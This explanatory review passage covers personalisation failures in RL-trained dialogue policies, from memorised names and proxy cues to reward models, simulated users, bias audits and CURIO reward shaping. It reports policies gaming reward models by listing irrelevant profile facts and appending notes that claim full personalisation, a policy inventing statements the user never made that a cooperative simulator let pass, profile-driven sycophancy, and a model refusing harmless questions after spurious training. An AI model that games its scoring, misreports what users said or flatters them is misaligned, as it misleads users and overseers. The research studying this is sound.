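The hobbies in the exercise task may carry information about all five attributes the rule uses, not just personality, because the language model that wrote them had already seen those attributes. The experiment did not measure how much information they carry.

Age is a strong proxy for injury. The generator gives an injury or physical limitation to everyone aged 55 or over and to 10% of younger users. Guessing injury status from age would be right for 92% of users, compared with 72% for assuming that nobody is injured. In its sample conversation with Khloe, the baseline opens by asking for her name and age together, so even the turn that looks most like memorising can help predict whether she is injured.

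The same conversation suggests how a proxy can mislead. Khloe says that she loves reading, baking and spending time with her cat, that she prefers to be indoors and that she has no injuries. The baseline recommends home gym equipment, which is the right strategy for motivated introverts. But Khloe is an extrovert, which another policy learns by asking her, and she should have been offered a group class. A group class is also the best guess for an uninjured user who prefers to be indoors if nothing else is known, with a probability of 32% against 24% for home equipment. The baseline may have chosen home equipment because Khloe's hobbies make her sound like an introvert.

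Whether a proxy does harm overall depends on who the new users are. Suppose that 60% of users are introverts, and that 70% of introverts but only 20% of extroverts mention reading as a hobby. A policy that takes readers for introverts and everyone else for extroverts will be right about

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 74\%$$

of users. Assuming that everyone is an introvert would be right for only 60%. The hobby is helpful here, and it will be just as helpful with new users from the same population.

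Now suppose a library offers the service to its members, and 70% of them mention reading whatever their personality. The policy's accuracy falls to

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 54\%$$

which is worse than ignoring the hobby. A policy that asked people directly whether they were introverted would have no such problem.

A policy that memorised names fails with any new user, whatever population that user comes from. Testing on held-out users from the same generator can therefore expose such a policy, but it will miss one that relies on the real link between hobbies and personality.

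### What the usual defences can do

Wan and colleagues used early stopping when choosing their checkpoints. This limits memorising, but it can't make a policy ask a question it never learned to ask. It also does little to prevent reliance on proxies. According to Bayat and colleagues, a model learns the spurious feature before it memorises the exceptions, so an early checkpoint may already depend on that feature.

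The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model is too weak to prevent memorising. In the exercise task, a correct recommendation earned a reward of 3.0, and the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ was 0.02. Suppose the starting model gives the right strategy for some user a probability of 1%, and the policy learns to choose it every time. The KL divergence for that choice is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so the penalty is about 0.09. The expected reward rises by 2.97, so the penalty cancels only about 3% of the gain.

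A much larger coefficient would discourage memorising, but it would also discourage useful new questions. If the policy starts to ask a question every time that the original model would ask only 1% of the time, it incurs the same penalty of 0.09, and it gets no extra reward until it has learned to use the answer.

Training on more users would make the policy less likely to memorise names, because each user would come back less often. With the same 480,000 conversations, 8,000 users would appear 60 times each. With 80,000 users, each would appear six times, fewer than the eight random guesses needed on average to find the right strategy. If every conversation involved a different user, memorising a name would never help.

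Training on more users from the same generator would weaken chance associations with hobbies, but not the real link between hobbies and personality, so the policy could still end up only asking about hobbies. It also wouldn't make it easier to tell which question earned the reward. A policy that can no longer rely on names might learn to ask better questions, or it might stop improving sooner.

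## How reward models and simulated users reinforce the wrong cues

In the exercise task, a script compared each recommendation with the user's correct strategy, so the reward was always accurate. Most conversations have no correct answer to compare against, so a reward model has to score them, and it may give high scores to replies that look personal but don't suit the user. A simulated user can make this worse by agreeing with whatever the policy says.

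These faults are harder to detect than memorised names. A habit that earns a high score with any user will score just as well with new ones, so it produces no generalisation gap.

### One lesson for every student

Wan and colleagues ran a second experiment with Education Dialogue, where a teacher policy explains a topic to a simulated student. They kept two kinds of student, those who like stories and those who like hands-on activities, and reused the task's existing reward model, which had been trained on Gemini's comparisons of conversations. Gemini was instructed to look for clear, enthusiastic teaching that encouraged questions and active participation, but the instructions didn't mention how the student preferred to learn.

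The baseline trained on this reward settled on a "role-playing video" style, which matched neither kind of student. In a sample conversation about photosynthesis, the teacher proposes a video in which each chapter narrates part of the process. The student replies, "That sounds fun! I like stories." The teacher then adds a virtual-reality experience, quizzes, experiments and a mock greenhouse, but never asks how the student would like to learn. Wan and colleagues describe the reward for this style as spuriously high.

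A mixed lesson can score highest because a judge who doesn't know the student's type can at best score a lesson by its average value across types. In the earlier example with equal numbers of both types, a pure story lesson and a pure hands-on lesson each average 0.5. If a mixed lesson is worth 0.6 to every student, it scores higher than either. Asking students which kind they prefer and teaching that way would be worth 1 to every student, but this judge would still score each of those lessons at 0.5, so training gives the policy no incentive to ask.

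The actual reward model had more information than this, because it read the whole conversation, including the student's remark about stories. It could have learned to check whether the teacher acted on such remarks, but Gemini's instructions didn't include that check. The student's enthusiasm for every suggestion probably also helped the blend.

Wan and colleagues also asked Gemini to judge personalisation separately, this time telling it which style the student preferred. One of the policies with an extra reward for learning about the user beat the baseline in 76% of these comparisons. It won only 54% of the comparisons on ordinary conversation quality, which the baseline's own reward was based on. The quality score alone would have shown little difference between the two policies.

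The judge remained unreliable even when it was told about the student. Another policy won 92% of the personalisation comparisons against the baseline, but in its sample conversation the teacher keeps repeating the word "story" and hardly teaches photosynthesis.

### Reward for mentioning the user

The same thing can happen when a reward model sees a full profile of the user. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models a user's profile and trained them to answer single questions from that user. They began with a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on pairs of replies that GPT-4o had rated more than two points apart on a five-point scale. During reinforcement learning, the policy started listing facts from the profile and ending its answers with a note on how well they reflected those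 facts.

In one of their examples, Xiaoling, a research manager at a robotics company, wants a hotel restaurant with light meals and a high-tech atmosphere during an exhibition in Shanghai. The reply addresses her by name, mentions her Tesla Model Y, and compares the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of the servo motors she works on, although neither the car nor the motors are relevant to where she should eat. It ends with a statement that her background and preferences have been fully considered.

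The policy can do this without recognising Xiaoling, because it can copy the details from any profile it receives. Testing it on new users would therefore not expose the copying.

Testing the reward model on its own would not have given much warning either. On a benchmark of personalised replies, the 14-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored 78.7, and Zhu and colleagues' replacement for it scored 80.6. The benchmark's replies are fixed, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones and reinforces those that score well. Most of the policy's replies can therefore end up exploiting a weakness that affects only a few replies in the benchmark.

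The replacement is a *generative reward model*, which writes a short critique before giving its scores. It rates helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness from −5 to +5 and combines them as

$$S = 0.35\,S_{\text{help}} + 0.40\,S_{\text{pers}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{nat}}$$

Its instructions list specific deductions. The last column below applies the weights to show what each one costs overall.

| Fault in the reply | Deduction | Effect on $S$ |
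|---|---|---|
| Piling up irrelevant profile details | 3 from personalisation | −1.20 |
| Claiming the user did something they didn't | 3 from personalisation | −1.20 |
| Listing details rigidly or forcing metaphors | 2 from personalisation | −0.80 |
| Adding a comment to raise the score | 2 from naturalness | −0.50 |
| Addressing the user by full name | 1 from naturalness | −0.25 |
| Each 100 tokens over the recommended length, for a simple question | 1 each from helpfulness and naturalness | −0.60 |

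Zhu and colleagues also had the policy revise its replies in response to the critiques and trained it on both the original and revised versions. The revised answer to Xiaoling leaves out her name, her car and the closing note. It recommends two restaurants near the exhibition hall and suggests when to book.

GPT-4.1 compared each model's replies with GPT-4o's on 300 questions, and the results were statistically corrected for length. The 7-billion-parameter policy won 51.8% of comparisons with the Bradley–Terry reward, 59.5% with the generative reward model, and 64.1% when revisions were added to the latter. Its replies averaged 995, 409 and 447 tokens respectively. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, the full method raised the win rate to 76.8%, from a baseline that the paper reports as 61.6% in its table and 65.2% in its text.

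With 300 questions, the standard error of each win rate is up to 2.9 percentage points, so the 7.7-point improvement from changing the reward model is firmer evidence than the 4.6-point improvement from revisions. The new reward model also penalised long answers, so it is unclear how much of its improvement came from discouraging superfluous profile details. A 1,000-token answer to a simple question could lose three times as much for its length as for superfluous details. Another limitation is that a list of deductions covers only the tricks its writers have thought of.

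*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models were less accurate when they simply received the user's profile than when they received none. The profiles consist of past interactions, so a model has to work out what they imply for the current question.

### Simulated users who don't object

The policy that kept telling users "You mentioned" comes from *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ask five questions about a user's preferences. Another model then wrote a reply based on the answers. The paper used 100 problems in each of four areas (medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning), with 50 simulated users per problem. A reply could vary in 20 to 30 ways, such as tone or level of detail, but a typical user cared about only two to four of them. The policy received a reward only at the end,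 for how well the reply suited the user.

The invented statements appeared in a version of the experiment with a cooperative user, who added a sentence or two to each answer. In the published example, the user is Piotr, a violin maker from Kraków with a question about a psychiatric diagnosis. He wants the symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and an explanation he can take in at his own pace. The policy tells him he mentioned a preference for "social learning energy" and, later, some knowledge of transfusion-related complications, but he had mentioned neither. It uses up its five questions without discovering either thing he wants.

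A real person might well have asked, "When did I say that?" The policy would then have had to use a turn to recover, and would probably have received less reward. The simulated user didn't challenge the mistake, so the policy wasn't penalised for it in training, and the researchers conclude that this masked the failure. They call the pattern systematic, but the example is a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often the policy did this. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the wider risk that a policy learns to exploit simulators that agree with its errors, gaining their approval without completing the task.

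For their main comparison, the researchers switched to a passive user, who gives brief answers and volunteers nothing, and had the policy ask for ratings on a list of preferences. The policy still failed to adapt to individual users. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions. On the mathematics problems, users' answers never changed what it asked next.

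The scoring scale ran from 0%, for a reply written with no information about the user's preferences, to 100%, for one written with all of them. The trained policy averaged 68.5% across the four areas. A baseline that asked nothing and assumed every user had average preferences scored 75.5%, and a separate Bayesian questioning method scored 80.8%. Making the simulator less cooperative removed one way of hiding the problem, but the policy still hadn't learned which questions were worth asking.

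Simulated users can also reveal too much. In Education Dialogue, a separate model could identify the student's preferred style by the third turn in about 70% of the baseline's conversations, compared with 50% by chance. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to students stating their preference without being asked. A policy that usually receives this information without asking has less to gain from learning to ask for it.

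*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing the customer in 165 tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The models were more cooperative than the people, gave complete information at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. On a 100-point index of how closely users resembled people, the best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

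### From simulated users to people

Training against unrealistic users would matter less if the resulting policy still worked well with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user, and asked 283 people to compare the results.

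When an assistant was trained with a language model prompted to play the user, its reward rose, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points). The figure was 58.1% (±3.8) when the simulator had first been trained on real users' messages. Giving the prompted model a variety of personas improved the assistant's results on a benchmark of real requests but did not close the gap. The experiment measured general quality rather than personalisation, but it shows that a policy can improve steadily with a simulated user without becoming more useful to people.

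In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 550 real chatbot conversations from 50 users and had people judge three stages of personalisation, from working out facts about a user to writing a reply that used them.

In the first stage, a language model extracted facts about users from their conversations, and annotators made 5,949 judgments of whether those facts were justified. An additional 22% of the facts were problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Of the facts annotators questioned, 53.9% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. Others came from taking a task literally. For example, the model attributed five years of marketing experience to a user who had asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant.

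The second stage used 11,919 judgments about which facts should affect the reply to a new request. Each annotator considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the five language models marked 40–60% as relevant. In one example, a smaller model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

The models agreed with one another more than the people did. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.597 between models, 0.426 between people and 0.300 between models and people. Adding more models as judges therefore may not correct one model's bias, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

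In the third stage, models wrote replies using only the facts that people had judged relevant, so mistakes from the second stage could not affect the result. Annotators compared these replies with generic ones in 1,101 judgments and rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no preference, the annotators' average rating was 3.18, a slight preference for personalisation. The five model judges favoured personalisation more strongly, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02.

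Part of the disagreement involved replies that, like the one to Xiaoling, explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Several of the open-weight models rated these replies higher, whereas such mentions made a difference of only 0.03 points in human ratings. GPT-5.4 was close to the human annotators, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated replies with explicit mentions 0.39 points lower.

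Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own replies also tended to reward them more as judges. The correlation was 0.90, but across only five models. If it holds more widely, a developer who uses the same model as both policy and judge risks reinforcing whatever tendency the model already has.

Three annotators made these judgments on behalf of strangers, so the results don't show what the users themselves would have preferred. A machine-learning enthusiast might enjoy an example that an annotator found forced. The annotators also often disagreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.31 for the final replies), which may explain why Zhu and colleagues found much better agreement between GPT-4.1 and human experts (kappa of 0.71). Their experts agreed with one another at 0.70, which suggests that the replies they compared differed more clearly. A model judge could do well on such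 comparisons and still be unreliable when the differences are subtle.

### Why researchers still use simulated users

Cost is the most obvious reason to train with simulated users. Training in the exercise task may have involved as many as 480,000 conversations. If each took a person two minutes, a single training run would take 16,000 hours and cost $288,000 at the $18 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators. Wan and colleagues call live human interaction impractical for training. Suh and colleagues point out that simulation also spares people from talking to half-trained models.

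The correct answer for each simulated user is also known, as in the exercise task. A real person might need weeks to find out whether an exercise plan suits them, and annotators asked to predict this could easily disagree.

Suh and colleagues' results show that better simulators can make training more useful to people. In their benchmark tests, simulators trained on real messages also improved with size. The assistant beat its untrained version in 67.9% of comparisons after training with a 7-billion-parameter simulator and 75.0% after training with a 32-billion-parameter one, whereas larger role-playing models brought no clear gain. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for training agents, reports that a medium-sized open model trained with simulated users did better than proprietary models, and that tests with people confirmed the result.

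Simulated users also make shortcuts easier to study, because researchers control every detail about them and can swap a name or a hobby while leaving everything else unchanged.

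## Testing whether a model relies on names and biographies

Wan and colleagues do not report swapping names or hobbies to see whether the exercise policy's advice changed. Other researchers have run similar tests on large assistants and found that names and biographies affect replies, but none of these tests shows that an assistant has memorised particular people.

### Swapping the name

The simplest test is to change only the name in a conversation with a training user, which leaves the right strategy the same, and check whether the policy's recommendation changes.

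Replacing the user's name with one that no training user had prevents the policy from recognising the person by name. Using the name of a training user who needed a different strategy shows whether the policy now recommends what suited that other user.

The following numbers are invented. Two policies each advise 400 training users, first under their own names and then under the replacements.

| Name in the conversation | Result | Policy A | Policy B |
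|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | Right strategy | 88% | 88% |
| A new name | Right strategy | 70% | 70% |
| Another training user's | Right strategy | 28% | 70% |
| Another training user's | The other user's strategy | 62% | 20% |

Both policies lose 18 points when the name is new, so both have memorised something about their training users' names. Policy A has memorised a strategy for 60% of the names and follows it whatever the user says. Policy B relies on the user's answers and uses the name only when those answers would lead it to the wrong strategy. A new user who shares a training user's name would often get bad advice from policy A, but the shared name would not make policy B's advice worse.

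A policy can also use names as proxies for traits such as age. Khloe sounds younger than Dorothy, and age predicts injury in the exercise task. A policy that guesses age from names would treat Khloe the same if researchers renamed her Kayla, but might treat her differently if they renamed her Dorothy. The new names should therefore suggest the same age, sex and background as the old ones. Researchers can then use a second set of names that suggests different traits to measure how much the policy uses names as proxies.

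Some recommendations will change by chance because a policy samples its words at random. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) studied language models answering surveys in the role of a given person. To account for this randomness, it changed one field of the person's profile and compared the effect with the variation between repeated runs of the same profile. The same check would work for a dialogue policy.

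Long conversations are harder to test because the policy may respond to a new name by asking a different question, and the user's original replies then no longer fit. Researchers can keep the conversation fixed and compare only the final recommendation, but this misses any effect of the name on the policy's questions. They can instead rerun the whole conversation, but the simulated user may also talk differently under a new name.

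A swap that changes nothing shows only that the policy didn't need the name. It might still recognise the user from a life story.

### Shuffling hobbies and life stories

A hobby may identify a training user and may also indicate personality, so shuffling hobbies among users disrupts both signals at once. To separate the two, researchers can first give each training user the hobbies of an unseen user with the same five deciding attributes. These hobbies fit the user about as well as the originals did, but they did not appear in training. Researchers can then repeat the test with hobbies from randomly chosen unseen users.

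If $S$ is the success rate with training users, the two effects are

$$\text{memorising} \approx S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{matched}}, \qquad \text{proxy} \approx S_{\text{matched}} - S_{\text{random}}$$

The swapped-in hobbies have to come from unseen users. If two training users with the same five attributes exchanged hobbies, a policy that had memorised both users would still give the right answer, because both need the same strategy.

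The estimate for proxies is the less reliable of the two. Random shuffling produces contradictory profiles, such as a marathon runner with a bad knee, and a policy may do worse simply because of the contradictions.

Testing one detail at a time can also miss memorisation. If a policy can recognise Khloe from either her name or her life story, changing only one of them has no effect. Researchers should therefore first replace all the irrelevant details together, then restore them one by one to see which ones make the policy succeed again.

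### Removing the name

Researchers can have the user decline to give a name rather than give a different one. If the policy then succeeds less often with training users but not with unseen users, it had probably memorised names. If it succeeds less often with both groups, the name may have been a useful proxy, or the policy may handle a missing name badly.

Researchers can also retrain the policy on conversations without names. If the generalisation gap shrinks, names contributed to it. If the gap stays the same, names may still have contributed to it in the original policy, because the retrained policy may have switched to another identifier.

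A policy can be tested without changing the conversation by comparing its success with the ceiling for the questions it asked. If its success exceeds the ceiling only with training users, memorising is the likely cause. If it also exceeds the ceiling with unseen users, the policy must be using a proxy or something relevant that users volunteered. The comparison can't identify which detail was responsible.

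### Holding out whole groups

To detect whether a policy relies on a real link between hobbies and personality, researchers need to test it on a group in which that link is different, such as the library members in the earlier example. Testing on randomly chosen unseen users can't reveal this reliance.

If a policy has only memorised individuals, it should do about equally badly with random unseen users and with the held-out group. If it relies on a proxy, it should do well with the random users and worse with the group. Phan and colleagues' test with unfamiliar simulators follows the same idea.

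Success can fall even when the policy doesn't rely on a proxy. If researchers held out every injured introvert, the policy might fail because it had never learned what injured introverts need, so each combination of deciding attributes should still appear in training. The held-out groups must also be large enough to measure success precisely. With 20 users and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, which could easily hide a moderate effect.

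### What names do in large assistants

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a large name-swap test that OpenAI ran on its own models. The researchers attached names typical of women or men, or of four racial groups, to 1.1 million requests from ChatGPT users and generated new replies. They used only the first message of each chat because a changed reply could have changed what the user wrote next.

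GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Such pairs also arise by chance. If a model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name, a quarter of the pairs will match the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

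$$H = \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(\text{stereotype} \mid x) - P(\text{reversed stereotype} \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a user's request. A model that ignores names scores zero.

On random requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with people's for gender (0.86) but poorly for comparisons between Hispanic and White names (0.34), so the results on race are less certain. OpenAI still lists a first-person fairness evaluation in its 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6.

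A name can have little effect on a model's average response to everyday requests but a large effect on particular ones. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) sent 80,000 queries about salary negotiations to four models, changing only the job candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. In standard deviations, the differences ranged from 0.14 to 0.56.

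The models also ranked 25 items a candidate could negotiate. They gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher priority for men. These differences followed common stereotypes. Items that 500 US adults associated more with caregivers than with breadwinners tended to get lower priority for men relative to women (correlation −0.71).

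Comparing a name with no name can be misleading. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In one version, a stored memory gave the user's name. Compared with no name, names typical of Black Americans and names typical of White Americans changed the replies in almost the same pattern across requests (a correlation of about 0.99). Average outcomes for the two sets of names were also close, which matters because a correlation can miss a constant difference between groups. Most of the change therefore came from adding any name. The same caution applies to removing names from the exercise task.

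Names are also only one way users reveal who they are. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models recommended medical attention more often to Black users than to White users when their writing style signalled their identity. A name swap leaves the writing unchanged, so it can't detect this effect.

### Why a sensitive model need not have memorised anyone

These audits measure how a model responds to a kind of name. They use first names that thousands of people share and average the results over many names. If the model had memorised a training user, that person's name would affect its response but other names of the same kind would not, and averaging would hide the effect.

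Stereotypes in the pretraining text could explain the results even if the models memorised no users. The models' salary advice closely matches public opinion about caregivers and breadwinners, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because later training might also have taught or strengthened the stereotypes.

Eloundou and colleagues found that, on a selection of tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times more common before reinforcement learning than in the final models. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with text about infants for a user named Melissa and about chromosomes for a user named Anthony. The final model's answer to both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

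So these models were already sensitive to names before reinforcement learning, and later training reduced the effect. In the exercise task, by contrast, Wan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning taught the policy to use names. The earlier versions of OpenAI's models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so comparing them with later versions can't show how much of the bias came from pretraining.

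To test whether a commercial assistant has memorised users, researchers would need a list of people whose conversations the developer trained on and a matched list of people whose conversations it did not. Outside researchers rarely have either list, but a developer could run the test on its own data.

### Biographies and stored memories

Biographies change replies partly because they contain opinions that a model can agree with. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models tailored their answers to a user's biography. Newer assistants often receive such information automatically, from a saved profile or earlier conversations.

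In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages they wrote for invented users. Each message included a claim that a model might wrongly accept. A one-paragraph profile of the matching user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile changed the rate little.

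The users were synthetic, and the researchers had written each message to suit a particular profile, so the matching profile was more relevant to the message than a random one. That relevance could explain the result even if the model didn't recognise the users. The result does show that a profile's content matters, because adding just any paragraph about a person doesn't have the same effect.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to a permutation test. They took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic replies and reran them under 20 personalisation conditions. Only 5.5% of the cases depended on a specific profile, while 57.8% reflected a general tendency. In a separate test, they reversed the preference stated in the profile, and 94.8% of the replies switched sides. These results suggest that the models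 mostly side with whatever preference the profile states, regardless of who holds it.

A model can also use a profile without mentioning it. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 on a scale where 100 means no irrelevant references to the user. But when users asked for advice, it included only 46.9% of the useful options with a profile, compared with 86.5% without one. Wang and colleagues counted only options they considered useful for that user, so sensible tailoring doesn't easily explain the drop. Counting mentions of personal details would have missed most of this effect.

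Stored memories can make the problem worse. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), of the AI company Writer, tested three memory systems in *Recalling Too Well* and found rates of sycophancy up to 40% higher than when the model had the conversation itself. They mainly attribute this to the step that condenses a conversation into short notes, which can keep a user's misconception and drop the correction. *OP-Bench* (2026) also found that memory made replies more deferential, whatever the user's background and interests, but its evidence is a set of word clouds, which give little indication of the size of the effect.

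### Accidental triggers from training data

Training a language model to be an assistant can teach it to associate a behaviour with an irrelevant detail. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this *chunky post-training*, in a paper of that name, because developers assemble the data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If a collection also has a distinctive style or vocabulary, the model may learn to produce the behaviour in response to that instead of the intended cue.

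They built a search tool that finds such failures and used it on Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct sum. To check that the failures weren't due to chance, they reworded each prompt in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. For most of the behaviours they tested, the failure rate was still in the tens of per cent.

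Murray and colleagues traced the failure to its cause only in Tülu 3, an open model, because doing so requires the training data and its developers publish theirs. About 250 of the training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the premise of a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining the model without those examples, or with added examples of true claims, reduced the error, which is stronger evidence of the cause than a correlation would be.

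None of the traced triggers is a user's name or hobby. The closest is the language of the request. Tülu 3 gives unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian. Another trigger is a backstory in a mathematics problem, but it describes a character in the problem, not the user.

The trigger that most resembles a memorised name is a product name, "iPhone 13". Tülu 3's data include several refusals to give confidential details of the phone, and the model learned to refuse harmless questions about it as well. A few examples were enough to tie a proper noun to a response. A person's name that always appears with the same response could become a trigger in a similar way, but the study doesn't show that this happens. It also covers only single replies, and it traces the triggers to supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened them, but generally did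 not remove them.

Earlier conversation also weakened these effects. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true claims about inventions when other exchanges came first, even when those exchanges were examples of rejection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the user's message. A test that uses one short prompt may therefore overstate how much a name or biography matters later in a conversation.

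## Rewarding the policy for learning about the user

A reward at the end of the conversation gives little indication of which questions helped, so Wan and colleagues added a second reward after every turn, based on how much that turn improved an estimate of the user's type. They call the method Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective (CURIO). When the policy asks about injuries, it receives this reward as soon as the user answers, but it receives no extra reward for learning the user's name.

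### One turn of training

CURIO training uses four language models. The policy talks to a simulated user, which stays fixed. A reward model scores the finished conversation, except in the exercise task, where a script does. The user model updates its belief about the user after each reply.

At turn $t$, the policy asks a question and the simulated user replies. The user model reads the longer transcript and moves from belief $b_t$ to belief $b_{t+1}$. The training program compares the two beliefs and credits any improvement to the question:

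$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{belief}}$$

The task reward is zero until the last turn, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added reward. The policy has the user model only during training, so by the time it is deployed it must have learned what to ask people and how to use their answers.

The table below lists several ways to measure an improvement in a belief $b$. In it, $u^*$ is the user's true type and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The entropy $H(b) = -\sum_u b(u)\log b(u)$ measures uncertainty, and falls to zero when $b$ assigns probability 1 to one type.

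| Version | Added reward for turn $t$ | Uses the true type? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\gamma\, b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
| Log-accuracy | $\gamma \log b_{t+1}(u^*) - \log b_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
| Entropy | $H(b_t) - \gamma H(b_{t+1})$ | No |
| Information gain | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_{t+1}\,\Vert\, b_t)$ | No |

The accuracy version rewards a higher probability for the true type. The log-accuracy version rewards proportional increases, so going from 5% to 10% receives the same reward as going from 40% to 80%. The entropy version rewards the policy when the user model becomes more certain, whether or not the model is right. Information gain measures how far the belief has moved in any direction.

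### Khloe's conversation, question by question

In the exercise task, the user model treats each of the eight strategies as a user type. It extracts the five deciding attributes from the conversation and considers every possible value of any that are missing. The table shows the probability the published classifier gives to a group class, the right strategy for Khloe, as she reveals facts about herself, and the reward each answer would earn. These figures are calculated from the classifier's probabilities, not reported in the paper, and they leave out discounting.

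| Khloe reveals | Belief in the right strategy | Accuracy | Log-accuracy | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.144 | – | – | – | – |
| Her name | 0.144 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No injury | 0.192 | 0.048 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Prefers indoors | 0.32 | 0.128 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Extrovert | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The personality question earns the highest reward in every version. Khloe's answer to it rules out both a home-equipment plan and a personal trainer. The remaining 20% is for a gym discount, which would suit her if her income were low.

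The accuracy reward for a question depends partly on when the policy asks it. If the policy asked about personality first, the belief would rise from 0.144 to 0.36, and the accuracy reward would be 0.216 instead of 0.48. The log-accuracy reward would be 0.92 in either order, because Khloe's answer multiplies the belief by 2.5 whenever she gives it. Accuracy therefore gives more credit to the question that completes the user's profile, while log-accuracy spreads credit more evenly across the questions.

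Ordinary training can identify useful questions only by comparing many finished conversations. CURIO rewards each useful question separately, even if the policy then recommends the wrong strategy. The policy can therefore learn to ask about personality before it has learned what to do with the answer, which helps because each skill is hard to learn without the other.

### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

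Adding a reward can backfire, because a policy may learn to collect the extra reward at the expense of its task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of added reward avoids this. In *potential-based reward shaping*, the designer assigns a number $\phi$, called a potential, to every state and adds

$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

to the reward for each step. Under the theorem's conditions, any policy that was best before the change is still best after it. The accuracy, log-accuracy and entropy versions have this form, with potentials of $b(u^*)$, $\log b(u^*)$ and $-H(b)$. Information gain does not. Wan and colleagues hypothesise that the potential-based versions simply make a good policy easier to learn.

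One can check the guarantee by adding up the extra rewards over a conversation of $T$ turns. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\phi(b_{t+1})-\phi(b_t)\big] = \gamma^T\phi(b_T)-\phi(b_0)$$

The policy affects the final belief $b_T$ but not the starting belief $b_0$. In an endless conversation, that effect doesn't matter as long as the potential is bounded, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. A real conversation ends after a few turns, so the guarantee holds only if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end.

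In Khloe's case, the accuracy version adds 0.656 in reward for the three answers. Setting the final potential to zero would subtract 0.80 on the last turn, leaving a total of −0.144, the same total as for a policy that learned nothing about her. With this correction, the policy therefore receives the added reward early and loses all of it by the end.

On their project page, Wan and colleagues invoke the theorem without mentioning this correction. Without it, the policy keeps a bonus for every conversation that ends with an accurate belief, and this can change which policy is best. Suppose a teacher could use the last turn of a lesson to ask another question about the student, which would raise the belief from 0.8 to 0.9 but make the lesson worse by 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the teacher would gain from asking, even though no time remains to use the answer.

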